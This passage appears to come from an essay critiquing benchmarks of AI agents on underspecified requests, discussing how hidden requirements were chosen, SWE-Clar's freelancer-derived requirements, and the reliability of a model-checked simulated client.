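That check compares the result with the original task, even if the user later asks for something else. In another case, the original task named three businesses, but the simulated user asked only for a gym nearby. The agent found one that met her request, but it failed every requirement of the original task. Part of the measured loss therefore comes from scoring the agent on a task that differs from the user's request.

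The requirements that researchers remove may also differ from those people omit. A person is likely to leave out what seems obvious to her or what she hasn't thought about, whereas Vijayvargiya and colleagues chose at random which types of information to hide. The study of research agents has better evidence, because it drew its three types of missing information from the 176 pairs of real queries. Scope was missing in 45% of the first queries, technical terms in 37% and preferences in 33%. Only 21% lacked more than one type, so the severe losses in the table for research agents come from queries that are vaguer than most. However, all the real queries came from only three junior researchers.

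SWE-Clar is closer to real omissions, since its requirements come from what clients told freelancers. But the researchers left out design work they couldn't test objectively, which is where clients probably have the most trouble saying what they want. When a client changed her mind during a job, the researchers used the requirements she finally confirmed, so the simulated client starts with requirements that the real one may have worked out only as the job went on.

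The simulated client is also more reliable than many real clients would be, because a second model checked its replies before the assistant saw them. A real client who misremembers her own refund policy has no such check. The second model sent back 561 of 4,418 replies for revision. About 300 of those first drafts, or 7% of all replies, were wrong, and the checks corrected most of them.
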